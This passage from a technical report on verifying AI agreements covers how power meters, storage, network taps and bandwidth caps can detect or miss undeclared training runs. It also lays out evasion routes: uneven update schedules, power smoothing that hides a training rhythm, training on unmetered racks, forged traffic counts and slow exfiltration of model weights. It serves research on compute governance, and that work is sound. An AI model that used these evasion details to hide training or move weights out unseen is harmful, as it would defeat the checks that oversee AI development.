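of the progress that a perfect update would make. B is the number of small batches the GPUs process before the update, and B₀ depends on how much the gradients vary from one batch to the next. Larger updates make more progress, but each additional batch adds less. In the researchers' experiment B₀ was about 14 and an ordinary update used 8 batches, so two ordinary updates make 36% + 36%, or about 73%. If the operator splits the same 16 batches into one update of 2 and one of 14, they make 12.5% + 50%, or 62.5%. Uneven updates waste data, and very uneven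 ones waste a lot of it.

To measure the waste, the team trained a small language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text, using one A100 and repeating each schedule three times. They then compared how much text disguised and ordinary training needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The first form of variation needed 267% more text than ordinary training, which reached the same loss after about 110 million tokens. The second form needed 93% more, and 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and ordinary runs.

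The best disguise therefore requires a little under twice the computing, within the range of 1.4 to 3.3 times that Gargiulo and Kulp found for disguises against a current probe. This estimate is uncertain because the formula describes the loss only roughly. It predicted 163% for the first form, but the researchers measured 267%. The formula also implies that uneven updates waste little computing when B₀ is much larger than an ordinary batch, because progress is then nearly proportional to the number of batches. It is unknown whether the proportion of extra computing would be larger or smaller for a frontier model than for a model with 30 million parameters.

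The second form of variation also hid more than the first, with about a third of the overhead. These two results suggest that better hiding doesn't always require more overhead, which makes it harder for a verifier to estimate the overhead of a good disguise. The researchers say that they searched only a limited number of schedules and never combined disguises, so a more determined operator might find a disguise with less overhead.

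The verifier can recover some of the loss by adding up the evidence from all paths instead of scoring only the best one. This raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second, but it still missed most of the windows that the best-path detector had missed. These rates are for single five-minute windows, though, and a run that lasts for days gives the verifier hundreds of them.

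The perfect result against dilution may not hold when inference hides the training run. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the large run's share of the site, they gave the freed power to small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own, rather than to inference. Mixing training with inference was the hardest disguise to detect in both single-GPU studies. In a side test with single jobs, more elaborate classifiers detected every training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. But no test covers a training run with a smaller share, hidden beneath a large amount of serving, which is probably what an operator with many customers would try.

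### An unchecked model of serving

All of these results come from simulated power. The simulation of training has reasonable support, and the real traces in Krajacic and colleagues show swings at least as deep. The simulation of inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of serving against measured traces. The detector's threshold comes from simulated inference, so its false-alarm rate is reliable only if that model is accurate.

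GPUs serving language models can produce a regular power cycle that the simulated serving load lacks. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, published the same month, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of A100, H100 and H200 GPUs ten times a second while the GPUs served language models. When the researchers kept 32 requests in progress at all times and made every answer 512 tokens long, the power repeated in a regular cycle because the requests started together, finished at about the same time and were replaced together by a new group. A cycle took between 2.5 and 26 seconds, depending on the model, the chip and the number of GPUs.

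Only the fastest of these cycles, at about three seconds or less, fall inside the detector's range, but it could still pick up the overtones of slower ones. On four A100s serving one model, power stayed level and then jumped by about 400 watts every 5.3 seconds, and short, sharp jumps like these have strong overtones. Wang and colleagues also found that the power draw of GPUs serving one model together rises and falls almost in unison, so a large model spread over many chips could produce a sizeable swing.

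But the test conditions were artificial, because real answers vary in length. When Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from real users, the GPUs either stayed close to their power limit with a few brief dips or switched irregularly between idle and busy. A large site also runs many separate servers whose cycles don't line up. In the site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated from measured servers, the variation in power relative to its average fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the whole site. The main pattern left was the daily rise and fall in demand. A regular cycle is therefore unlikely to dominate the power draw of a site that answers many different users, but it is more likely at a site that runs large batches of similar requests.

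The simulated serving is deliberately noisy, which makes the large training run harder to find but also hides the small permitted jobs. That may be why leaving those jobs out changed the detection rate by no more than two points. A rough calculation with the sizes in the model of Kimpson and colleagues suggests that, if about a thousand independent copies shared the serving, a permitted fine-tuning job using just over 1% of the site's power would begin to stand out above the serving noise. The detector scores how far a rhythm stands out, regardless of how many megawatts it involves, so it could raise an alarm at a site that was keeping to the rules.

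A verifier could correct for this by setting the threshold from recordings of the actual site, as Kimpson and colleagues recommend. An operator could spoil these recordings by training while the verifier collects them, as with Kimpson's reference recordings for single GPUs. The team plans to record real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but does not yet have the equipment.

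## Equipment and practices that smooth a site's power draw

A site meter can detect a training run only if the run's power swings reach the meter. Data centre operators are already working to remove those swings, because a grid has to produce as much power as its customers use at every moment, and its generators can't follow a load that changes by tens of megawatts within a second.

In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while exchanging data. A fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need more than a minute to follow one dip. Because the turbine can't keep up, the grid's voltage and frequency change, which can damage generators and other customers' equipment.

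### Why a regular swing worries grid engineers

A power swing that repeats at a steady rate can also cause resonance, in which small regular pushes build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges where this can happen. Below about one cycle a second, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other through long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 cycles a second, neighbouring generators can swing against each other. Above about 7 cycles a second, the shaft that joins a turbine to its generator can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. Most of the fluctuation in their own training run fell in the first two ranges.

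Choukse and colleagues say that several utilities have documented effects of synchronized computing loads, but the best-known incidents had other causes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, investigated the main example, a disturbance in 2019. Choukse and colleagues trace it to an unstable generating unit in Florida that swung by about 200 megawatts, and say that it caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, blame an oscillating load and say that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Mughees and colleagues explain that Northern Virginia suddenly lost gigawatts of data centre load in 2024 and 2026 because sites switched to backup power after faults on transmission lines, not because of training swings.

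Still, grid operators take the risk seriously. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert naming AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid. Utilities may limit how fast a site's power can rise or fall, how far it can fluctuate over short periods, and how much of the fluctuation can be at dangerous frequencies. According to Jensen and colleagues, some new data centre projects have failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause. An operator who smooths the load therefore has a good excuse, and a verifier can't simply demand that the operator stop.

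### Filler computation

The quickest way to smooth a site's power draw is to have software run calculations on GPUs that would otherwise be waiting for data. The results go unused, but the work keeps the GPUs' power draw up and requires no new equipment.

Choukse and colleagues built a program of this kind, called Firefly, which runs matrix multiplications when a GPU's activity falls below a set level. It could raise power to the chip's full rating, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But the program has to check each GPU about once a millisecond, which uses a considerable share of the server's CPU capacity. A cloud company also needs its customer's cooperation to use Firefly, because it usually can't run its own software on GPUs it has rented out.

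Meta uses a simpler version, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. Its monitoring was too slow to start and stop filler work at each dip, so the filler runs all the time and backs off when training needs the same circuits. The filler draws up to about 800 watts on a chip that Meta limits to 1,020, and it slows training by less than 3%. The paper reports that the filler "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a cluster that spans a whole region of Meta's data centres, but it gives no figure for any remaining swing.

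Oracle apparently does something similar, though the evidence is second-hand. BTW Media's *AI workload volatility raises data centre power waste*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, describes a signal that Oracle reads from its GPUs every few milliseconds to trigger filler work. Microsoft has given less detail. Brijesh Warrier, one of Choukse's co-authors, said on the company's blog in October 2025 that running its largest supercomputers had required stabilizing the load on the utility.

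The main drawback is the extra electricity used. At the site of 10,000 GPUs described earlier, power falls by 2.1 megawatts for 30% of every second. Filling each dip completely takes an average of 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 megawatts, or about 15 megawatt-hours a day, which raises the site's electricity use by 10%.

Filler changes what the chip itself draws, so it affects every sensor from the chip's cable outwards. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can't record the slow swing anyway, but their extra rule for detecting diluted LoRA relies on the brief dip during the optimizer update. Filler that runs whenever the arithmetic units are free would probably fill that dip too. Nobody has tested the probe on a GPU running filler.

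It is also unclear how well filler hides a run from a site meter. The tracker built by Kimpson and colleagues found every simulated run whose dips they had made shallower, so it could still find a swing too small to trouble a utility. But if Meta's filler removes the pulses completely, a site meter would record nothing to track. A recording from a fast meter with the filler running would settle this.

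### Limits inside the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 chip has built-in power smoothing. The operator can limit how fast the chip's power rises and falls, and can set a minimum power level while a job is running. When the job ends, the chip stays at that minimum for a set time and then reduces its power gradually. The chip's own power controller does this, so it reacts faster than software that reads sensors. As with filler, keeping power above the minimum uses extra energy.

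Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a real GB200 with an artificial load that switched between high and low power, using a floor of 65% of the chip's rating. They simulated a realistic load, a training run recorded on older chips, and found that a 90% floor increased its energy use by 10.5%. They also note that the feature wears out with use, which the chip tracks with a counter.

The chip's power floor can't go above 90% of its rating, and its draw may briefly rise to 110%, so it can still vary by at least 20% of the rating. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. The chip can't meet that limit without filler work or energy storage.

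The same gap leaves a power swing that a verifier could detect. On the example site, a 90% floor would reduce each GPU's dip from 210 watts to 70, so the site's draw would still swing by 0.7 megawatts, a tenth of its peak. The floor makes the dips shallower but doesn't change when they happen. The simulated meter in the study by Kimpson and colleagues had an error of about 0.5%, so a 10% swing should be easy to detect.

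### How much energy a store has to hold

Filler workloads and power floors waste electricity to keep the load high. Energy storage, such as a capacitor or battery, instead charges during the dips and discharges while the GPUs compute, so the grid supplies a steady average.

On the example site, power is high for 0.7 seconds and then 2.1 megawatts lower for 0.3 seconds. To hold the grid's supply at the average, the store has to provide 0.63 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and then absorb 1.47 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. Both come to the same energy:

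2.1 MW × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.44 megajoules, or about 0.12 kilowatt-hours.

The store needs to hold only about 0.12 kilowatt-hours, which the site uses in about 70 milliseconds. The difficulty is that the equipment must handle 1.47 megawatts and switch between charging and discharging twice a second, for 86,400 cycles a day. About 10.6 megawatt-hours pass through the store each day. If a tenth of that is lost as heat, the loss is about one megawatt-hour, a fifteenth of what filler work would use.

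The energy that storage must handle in each cycle grows with the length of the step. A run with five-second steps would need five times as much storage as one with one-second steps and the same power swing. Smoothing the start and stop of a whole job would take far more, and Choukse and colleagues think storage for such rare events would be too expensive. They recommend storage for the regular swings and the chip's own limits for the beginning and end of a job.

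### Capacitors and batteries

NVIDIA's GB300 racks, announced in 2025, have capacitors in their power supplies. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares the new supply with an older one on the same rack and workload. The old supply passed the rack's power spikes on to the grid. The new one drew much steadier power from the grid, with peaks about 30% lower during training of a language model, though the power it delivered to the rack had the same spikes. Energy storage can't lower the peak below the average, so average power in this test was at most about 70% of the original peak. The middle values of Ko and Zhu's model put the average at 90% of the peak, so either the dips in NVIDIA's test were deeper or its peaks included very brief spikes.

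The capacitors take up about half of the power supply's volume and, according to NVIDIA, hold 65 joules for each GPU. The example site needs 44 joules per GPU in each cycle, so in theory the capacitors could flatten a shallow dip that comes once a second, but not deep or slow ones. If the power draw of the same 700-watt chips dipped by 80%, each chip would need about 118 joules. Jensen and colleagues say that the capacitors cover only changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds, roughly how long 65 joules can run a modern chip at full power. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, who called the supply "a moderate big deal" and pointed out that it is limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

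Batteries can cover longer swings. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that combines a battery with a passive electrical filter for a 10-kilowatt rack. When sensors detect a change in the rack's power, the battery makes up the difference at once, then gradually shifts the load back to the grid, without involving the training software. In their test, the rack's power dropped by 80% almost instantly, while its draw from the grid declined gradually over 30 seconds or more.

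Their control rule makes the grid's supply change at a rate of β × (rack power − grid power), where β sets how quickly the supply catches up. It follows that the share of a swing at frequency f that reaches the grid is

share = 1 / √(1 + (2πf / β)²).

If β is 0.1 per second, for example, about 1.6% of the 2.1-megawatt swing remains at one step a second, or about 33 kilowatts.

A battery doesn't necessarily hide the training run. It reduces all fluctuations at a given frequency by the same factor, including the random ones from serving, so the run's rhythm stands out from them about as clearly as before. The rhythm disappears when it becomes too small for the meter to resolve, or smaller than the noise from equipment without batteries, such as pumps and fans. A precise meter therefore matters more at a site with storage. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a different kind of filter impaired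 detection the most. It suppressed a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm and left the noise on either side.

Operators can also put one large battery where the site connects to the grid. Jensen and colleagues list this among existing approaches but name no operator that uses it against training swings. The battery protects the grid, but the full swing still travels through the cables inside the building. Choukse and colleagues prefer storage in the racks for that reason, although they tested it only in simulation. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes both capacitors for short swings and batteries for long ones in its coming power designs. If such designs become standard, many sites will unintentionally hide part of the training rhythm in their power draw.

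### What reaches each sensor

| Method | Site meter | Probe on the GPU's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Little or no rhythm, by Meta's account | The filled-in draw, with filler mixed into the training pattern |
| Power floor in the chip | A smaller swing with the same timing | The same smaller swing |
| Capacitors in power supplies | Deep or slow swings, partly flattened | No change |
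| Batteries in racks | A small remnant of the swing | No change |
| Battery at the grid connection | A small remnant outside the battery, the full swing inside | No change |

Most of the table is inferred from how each method works, because nobody has published a test of a training detector at a site that uses any of these methods.

Storage is also an exception to the argument that hiding training always slows it or makes learning less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a store large enough to flatten the load would not slow training. The operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle, but might have to buy the equipment anyway to satisfy the utility.

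### Moving the meter inward

Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the store and the GPUs, where the load still swings, or on the store itself. A store that flattens a training run has to charge and discharge in time with it. On the example site, the feed from the grid would look flat, but the power through the store's cable would swing by the full 2.1 megawatts every second, and that cable would not carry the site's large steady load. Other uses of a battery, such as covering an outage or shaving the daily peak, don't make it charge and discharge every second.

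This works well for one large battery in its own building but is harder when the storage sits in the racks. Meta's racks hold 36 GPUs each, so the example site would have about 280 racks and Meta's 83,000-chip site about 2,300. A verifier might not need a meter on every rack, because a large synchronous run produces the same rhythm in every rack it uses. If a run occupies a tenth of the racks, meters on 20 random racks would miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But an operator who knows which racks have meters can run the training in the others, so the verifier would have to move the meters or cover every rack.

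With capacitors inside the power supply, the verifier has to place the meter even deeper in the site, because the power swing appears only on the supply's output. That output is inside a rack that the operator's staff open for repairs. The verifier also loses the main advantage of a site meter, its single point of access.

Moving the meter doesn't help against filler and power floors, because the chip itself draws the smoothed power and no cable carries the original swing. The verifier can ask why a site that declares only serving needs filler, since serving should produce much smaller synchronized swings. The question is reasonable because filler wastes electricity, but an operator could plausibly answer that its cluster can run either training or inference, as Meta's engineers say of theirs.

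Operators will probably need fast power meters. Choukse and colleagues propose a safety system that monitors the power waveform across a data centre, analyses its frequencies in real time and intervenes when it detects a dangerous oscillation. Its meters would take nearly the measurement a verifier wants, at points inside the site where the operator may not yet have smoothed the power draw. The verifier couldn't trust the operator's readings, but it could ask to install its own sensors at the same points.

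## Network traffic as evidence of training

Filler computation and batteries can flatten the power draw of a training run, but the GPUs still have to pool their gradients over the network. That moves far more data than sending prompts and answers, so a verifier could look for training by counting the bytes that pass between machines. This contrast is becoming less reliable because some training methods now communicate rarely and some serving systems move a lot of data between machines.

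### What moves in each case

In data-parallel training, every server holds its own copy of the model, and the servers exchange gradients. If operators split a copy among several servers, those servers also exchange activations, the intermediate results that one part of the model needs from another.

Many operators also save memory by having each GPU store only a slice of the parameters. Before computing, the GPUs collect the missing slices from one another in an *all-gather*. Afterwards, in a *reduce-scatter*, they add up their gradients and each keeps the sums for its own slice. Rahman and Tajdari say that their chip-sensor classifier learned to recognize these two patterns, although its readings did not include the direct links between GPUs. Cisco, which sells data centre switches, says such exchanges are unusually demanding because all the GPUs in a cluster start sending at once, at the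 full capacity of their links.

Serving a model takes much less coordination between servers than training it. If a copy of the model fits on one server, only prompts and answers have to enter and leave that server. If a copy spans several servers, they exchange activations as they would in training, but separate copies don't have to exchange data. Traffic between copies is therefore the clearest difference between training and serving.

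### Bytes per step and bytes of text

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The same method works for a model with 70 billion. The gradients contain one number for each parameter, and each number takes up two bytes in a common format:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

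In data-parallel training, each server has to send and receive at least that much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, the average is 14 gigabytes a second in each direction. Shorter steps would raise the average. Operators can reduce the load on each server by splitting every copy of the model over several servers, which exchange only their own share of the gradients.

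For serving, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a GPU handles at most about 10,000 tokens a second and that a token takes two bytes. A server with eight GPUs would then move

8 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 160 kilobytes a second,

or about 90,000 times less than in training.

Text is often sent with extra formatting. In a chat service that shows the answer as the model writes it, this adds about 200 bytes to each token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). If every token in the example left the server this way, the traffic would rise to about 16 megabytes a second, and training would still move nearly 900 times as much.

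### What an observer can count, and where

An observer who can't read network traffic can still record its volume, direction and timing, and which machines it passes between. Servers pooling gradients send about as much as they receive, while a server loading a model only receives. The pattern of connections shows which machines belong to the same job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer could report only part of a run, so a regulator needs to know which chips took part.

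The timing of network traffic is harder to measure than its total volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin took a reading every 15 seconds, and their training traffic appeared as a flat line because each reading averaged over many short bursts. A slow traffic counter still gives the correct total, whereas a slow power meter misses the rhythm that a power-based detector needs.

Where network traffic is measured matters more than the speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares links inside servers with links between them, and Cankaya and colleagues consider traffic at the edge of the site.

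| Measuring point | Typical speed of a link | What passes there | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs, or between a GPU and its memory | Terabytes a second | Everything the GPUs exchange, in training and in serving | The links are proprietary or sealed into the chip package |
| Between servers | About 100 gigabytes a second | Gradients, and activations if a model spans servers | The operator controls the switches |
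| Edge of the site | About 12 gigabytes a second | Prompts, answers, training data and finished models | Gradients don't pass there if the run stays on one site |

Links between servers are the most useful place to look for training. The switches and network cards on these links already count the bytes they carry, but the operator controls this equipment and could forge the counts, just as it could forge readings from the GPU's own sensors.

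A *network tap* copies traffic directly from a link. On an optical fibre it can be a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light into a second fibre and has no software for the operator to change. Verifiers have not settled how to do this at the speed of a training network. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, including whether the signal needs amplifying after the split, how to follow traffic spread over several parallel lanes, and whether manufacturers can make enough suitable hardware in time. The verifier must also make sure that the operator hasn't laid a second cable to bypass the tap.

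### Taps that check the content

Most proposals for network taps involve more than counting. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use devices attached from outside: network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They think each method could provide meaningful evidence by itself, but that operators will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until substantially more research is done.

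In their design, taps record random samples of the data passing between servers or GPUs, including the small programs the GPUs run. Computers that both sides trust then rerun some of these programs and check whether the records match the work the operator declared. This could reveal much more than a count of bytes, such as whether the operator ran a different model from the one declared.

Tapping the network also creates problems that counting bytes doesn't. A tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it has to sample or process the data as they arrive. The GPUs may encrypt what they send, in which case the verifier needs some access to the keys. Baker and colleagues call the main step, confirming from the samples that the cluster ran only the declared program, "an unsolved problem". A verifier who only counts bytes has little trouble with storage,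 or with encryption, since encrypted gradients take up about as much space as unencrypted ones.

Cankaya and colleagues put their taps at the edge of the site instead. A device on every outside connection calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, for everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks the operator to hand over the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work without showing them to the verifier. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

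1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks find one about 96% of the time, however much traffic the site handles.

The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The operator can use a passive splitter to watch the hashes sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is leaving. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the same approach, relying on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* benchmarks the hashing step on ordinary processors and specialized network cards, and treats it as one part of a system that would also need memory wipes, recomputation and protection against hidden channels.

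Cankaya and colleagues say that a device at the edge of the site is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It doesn't detect training directly. Counting bytes alone would be a poor way to stop a finished model from leaving, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, about as much as the server in the example sends in two and a half hours of streamed answers. An operator could send the model out slowly without a noticeable rise in traffic, so the checks on content are needed to catch it. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal network, which carries the gradients, to later work.

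### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a pod would have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. Each pod could serve a model by itself, but pods could not exchange gradients fast enough to train one together. Inspectors would check the cables and use cameras to monitor for changes, so the verifier would not need to see the operator's code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth.

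Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of one megabyte a second between servers. At that speed, the 140 gigabytes of gradients in the example would take about 39 hours to transfer, whereas the whole step takes ten seconds in an ordinary run. Even a limit a hundred times higher would make the step last more than 20 minutes.

The limit has no effect on training inside a pod. Scher and colleagues' estimate for sixteen H100 chips implies that a pod of 128 would need only about three months to reach the training size that their draft treaty bans. With pods of that size, the limit would stop the largest runs but not every run the treaty forbids, so a verifier would need smaller pods or another check on what happens inside them.

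### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty. They connected two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, by an Ethernet link that could carry about 12 gigabytes a second. Their monitoring software counted the bytes passing between the servers.

The training jobs fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both servers. The inference jobs generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and short videos.

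| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, two models | About 1 to 3 gigabytes a second, averaged over time |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Low-communication training | None most of the time, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |

Training moved about 100,000 times as much data as text generation, a gap that is hard to close by slowing the job down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could defeat many methods based on power or bandwidth by making training 20% slower. But a run that is 20% slower sends roughly 20% less data each second, which hardly narrows the gap. To close it, the operator would have to change how the GPUs train.

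The experiment shows that the difference exists, but gives little evidence of how reliably a detector would find it at a real site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their threshold by looking at the traffic from the jobs in the experiment, so they had no held-out test, and they don't report detection or false-alarm rates for a varied set of jobs. Llama 2 70B ran on a single server, so the text test did not include the activations that a larger model would send between servers. The researchers also acknowledge that the operator could easily falsify the counts, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines.

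The image result suggests the limit would have to vary with pod size. The peaks of 700 kilobytes a second came from a service receiving one request every two seconds. A pod of 72 modern GPUs could generate images much faster and would exceed one megabyte a second without doing anything forbidden. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend basing the limit on the number of requests and the size of the output, but the verifier would then have to rely on the operator for some of that information.

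Loading a model also sets off their second alarm, which is triggered when more than 2 gigabytes pass between servers in an hour. A 70-billion-parameter model is seventy times that size. They suggest several solutions, including an exception for occasional bursts, or a server the verifier trusts, which would check a model before passing it on. The exception is risky because some kinds of training also communicate only in occasional bursts. A verifier who allowed it would also have to check the direction of the traffic, since loading a model sends data one way, while pooling training results sends it both ways.

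### Training that communicates rarely

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known method of this kind. Douillard and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to train one model on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, sometimes hundreds, exchanging gradients only within the group. Then the groups average the changes to their copies and continue from the same point.

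Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their two servers with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the model still made progress. Traffic that had been a steady 2 gigabytes a second now came in short spikes separated by long gaps. The spikes were still at least 15,000 times the average for text generation, and they set off the alarm.

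The same reduction in the 70-billion-parameter example would cut average traffic from 14 gigabytes a second to 140 megabytes a second. That is still 140 times the proposed limit, so the limit would slow the run severely. But it is only about nine times the traffic of a server that streams its answers with 200 bytes of formatting per token, so a detector would have a much smaller gap to use than with ordinary training. Methods that need less communication would shrink the gap further, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name Streaming DiLoCo (2025) and SWARM Parallelism (2023) as methods that may do this. Their test used two servers, so it doesn't show how well such methods would train a very large model under a strict limit.

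Light fine-tuning such as LoRA also sends less data between GPUs, because they exchange gradients only for the small set of added parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether the limit would stop such fine-tuning. They also left out reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

Training that communicates rarely also changes the readings of a site power meter. If the groups don't wait for each other at every step, their power swings partly cancel, like those of separate jobs. Kimpson and colleagues did not include this arrangement among the eight disguises they simulated. Each group would still have its own rhythm, so a meter on a smaller part of the building could detect it.

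### Serving that moves more data

Serving a model also increasingly takes more than one server. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts of the network that process a token, called experts, may sit on different GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 would need 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Operators therefore spread such models over many GPUs, and each token's intermediate results travel to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and back, layer after layer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that one copy of a model can occupy dozens of accelerators or even a few hundred, in training or serving. If that copy spans several servers, heavy traffic between them does not indicate training.

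Splitting prefill and decode between machines creates another large flow. After a GPU has read the prompt, it holds a set of numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, which the model needs to write its answer. If a different GPU writes the answer, the whole cache has to move. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that makes

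80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 kilobytes per token,

compared with about two bytes for the token itself. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, several pages of text, would need a transfer of about 650 megabytes. At the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, that would take eleven minutes.

If the server in the earlier example spent all its time on prefill and read 80,000 tokens a second, it would send out about 26 gigabytes a second, nearly twice what the training example sends. Even reading at a tenth of that speed, it would send 2.6 gigabytes a second, as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured during training. These serving figures are calculated rather than measured, and an operator can reduce the traffic by compressing the cache or reusing parts of it for similar prompts. Still, they mean the volume of traffic between servers can't distinguish training from this kind of serving. GPUs that do only prefill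 also produce the on-chip sensor readings most similar to those of training GPUs.

The traffic would still differ in direction and timing. Caches travel mostly one way, from the prefill machines to the decode machines, and a transfer starts whenever a prompt is ready. Gradients travel both ways between the same machines, and all the transfers start together. A detector that used these differences could probably tell caches from gradients when the operator isn't hiding anything, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarms use only rate and volume.

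Bandwidth limits can allow both kinds of serving if each pod can hold a whole copy of the model, including its prefill and decode machines. Traffic between pods is then little more than prompts and answers, so training again produces far more of it than serving does. But as models grow, pods must grow too, and a larger pod can train a larger model without sending anything across its boundary.

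## Heat, cooling and hourly electricity use

Power meters, current probes and network taps all need access to the site, but some slower signals are easier for an outsider to get. The utility already records a large customer's electricity use, usually every 15 to 60 minutes, and satellites photograph data centres without the operator's consent. These signals are too slow to show the once-a-second rhythm of a training run, so the verifier has to rely on how much energy a site uses and at what hours.

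### Why heat blurs the rhythm

A GPU turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. The heat warms the chip, then the metal or liquid that cools it, then the building's water loop, and finally the air outside. Each takes time to warm up and cool down, which evens out fast changes in the chip's heat output.

The simplest model describes this delay with a time constant τ, the time a temperature needs to cover about 63% of the distance to its new level after the power changes. If the power swings at frequency f, the temperature swings by only a share of what a lasting change of the same size would cause:

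share = 1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

The formula is the same as for the battery that Jensen and colleagues built, with τ in place of 1/β. At one cycle a second and a time constant of 10 seconds, 2πfτ is about 63, so 1.6% of the swing remains. With a time constant of 10 minutes, 2πfτ is about 3,770 and 0.03% remains. Slower swings are reduced much less.

| Length of one cycle | Time constant of 10 seconds keeps | Time constant of 10 minutes keeps |
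|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 1 minute | 69% | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | Almost 100% | 69% |
| 1 day | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Power draw at the 10,000-GPU site described earlier swings by 2.1 megawatts every second. If the cooling system has a time constant of 10 minutes, the heat leaving the building varies by about 560 watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the site's average load. Small changes in the weather or fan speed would hide this variation.

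Temperature sensors on the chip are closer to the source but have the same problem. Suppose a GPU runs 40 degrees hotter at 700 watts than at rest. A lasting drop of 210 watts would cool it by about 13 degrees, but with a time constant of 10 seconds, the once-a-second dips change its temperature by only about 0.2 degrees, and NVIDIA's monitoring software reports whole degrees. Real chips heat in stages, with the thin silicon responding faster than the metal around it, so a very precise sensor on the silicon would record larger swings. The slow stage can take minutes. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes an NVIDIA L40S GPU that warmed from 39 to 65 °C over 300 seconds while a program accessed its memory at high speed.

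A utility meter that averages power over 15 minutes nearly erases a once-a-second swing, shrinking it to at most 0.035% of its size. The site-level detector of Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second.

### Temperature in laboratory classifiers

Rahman and Tajdari's chip-sensor classifier uses temperature only through simple statistics such as the average and the spread. Its autocorrelation features cover power, memory use and how busy the GPU was, but not temperature. They give no separate score for temperature, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much temperature helped.

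Temperature may have helped mainly by showing how long and how hard a GPU had been working, which power shows sooner. Inference also heats a chip gradually. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded an NVIDIA A40 for 120 seconds while it ran language models, and its temperature climbed in steps, faster for larger models. They did not record training. Their aim was to identify which model was running, and being able to do that is a privacy problem for any monitoring scheme.

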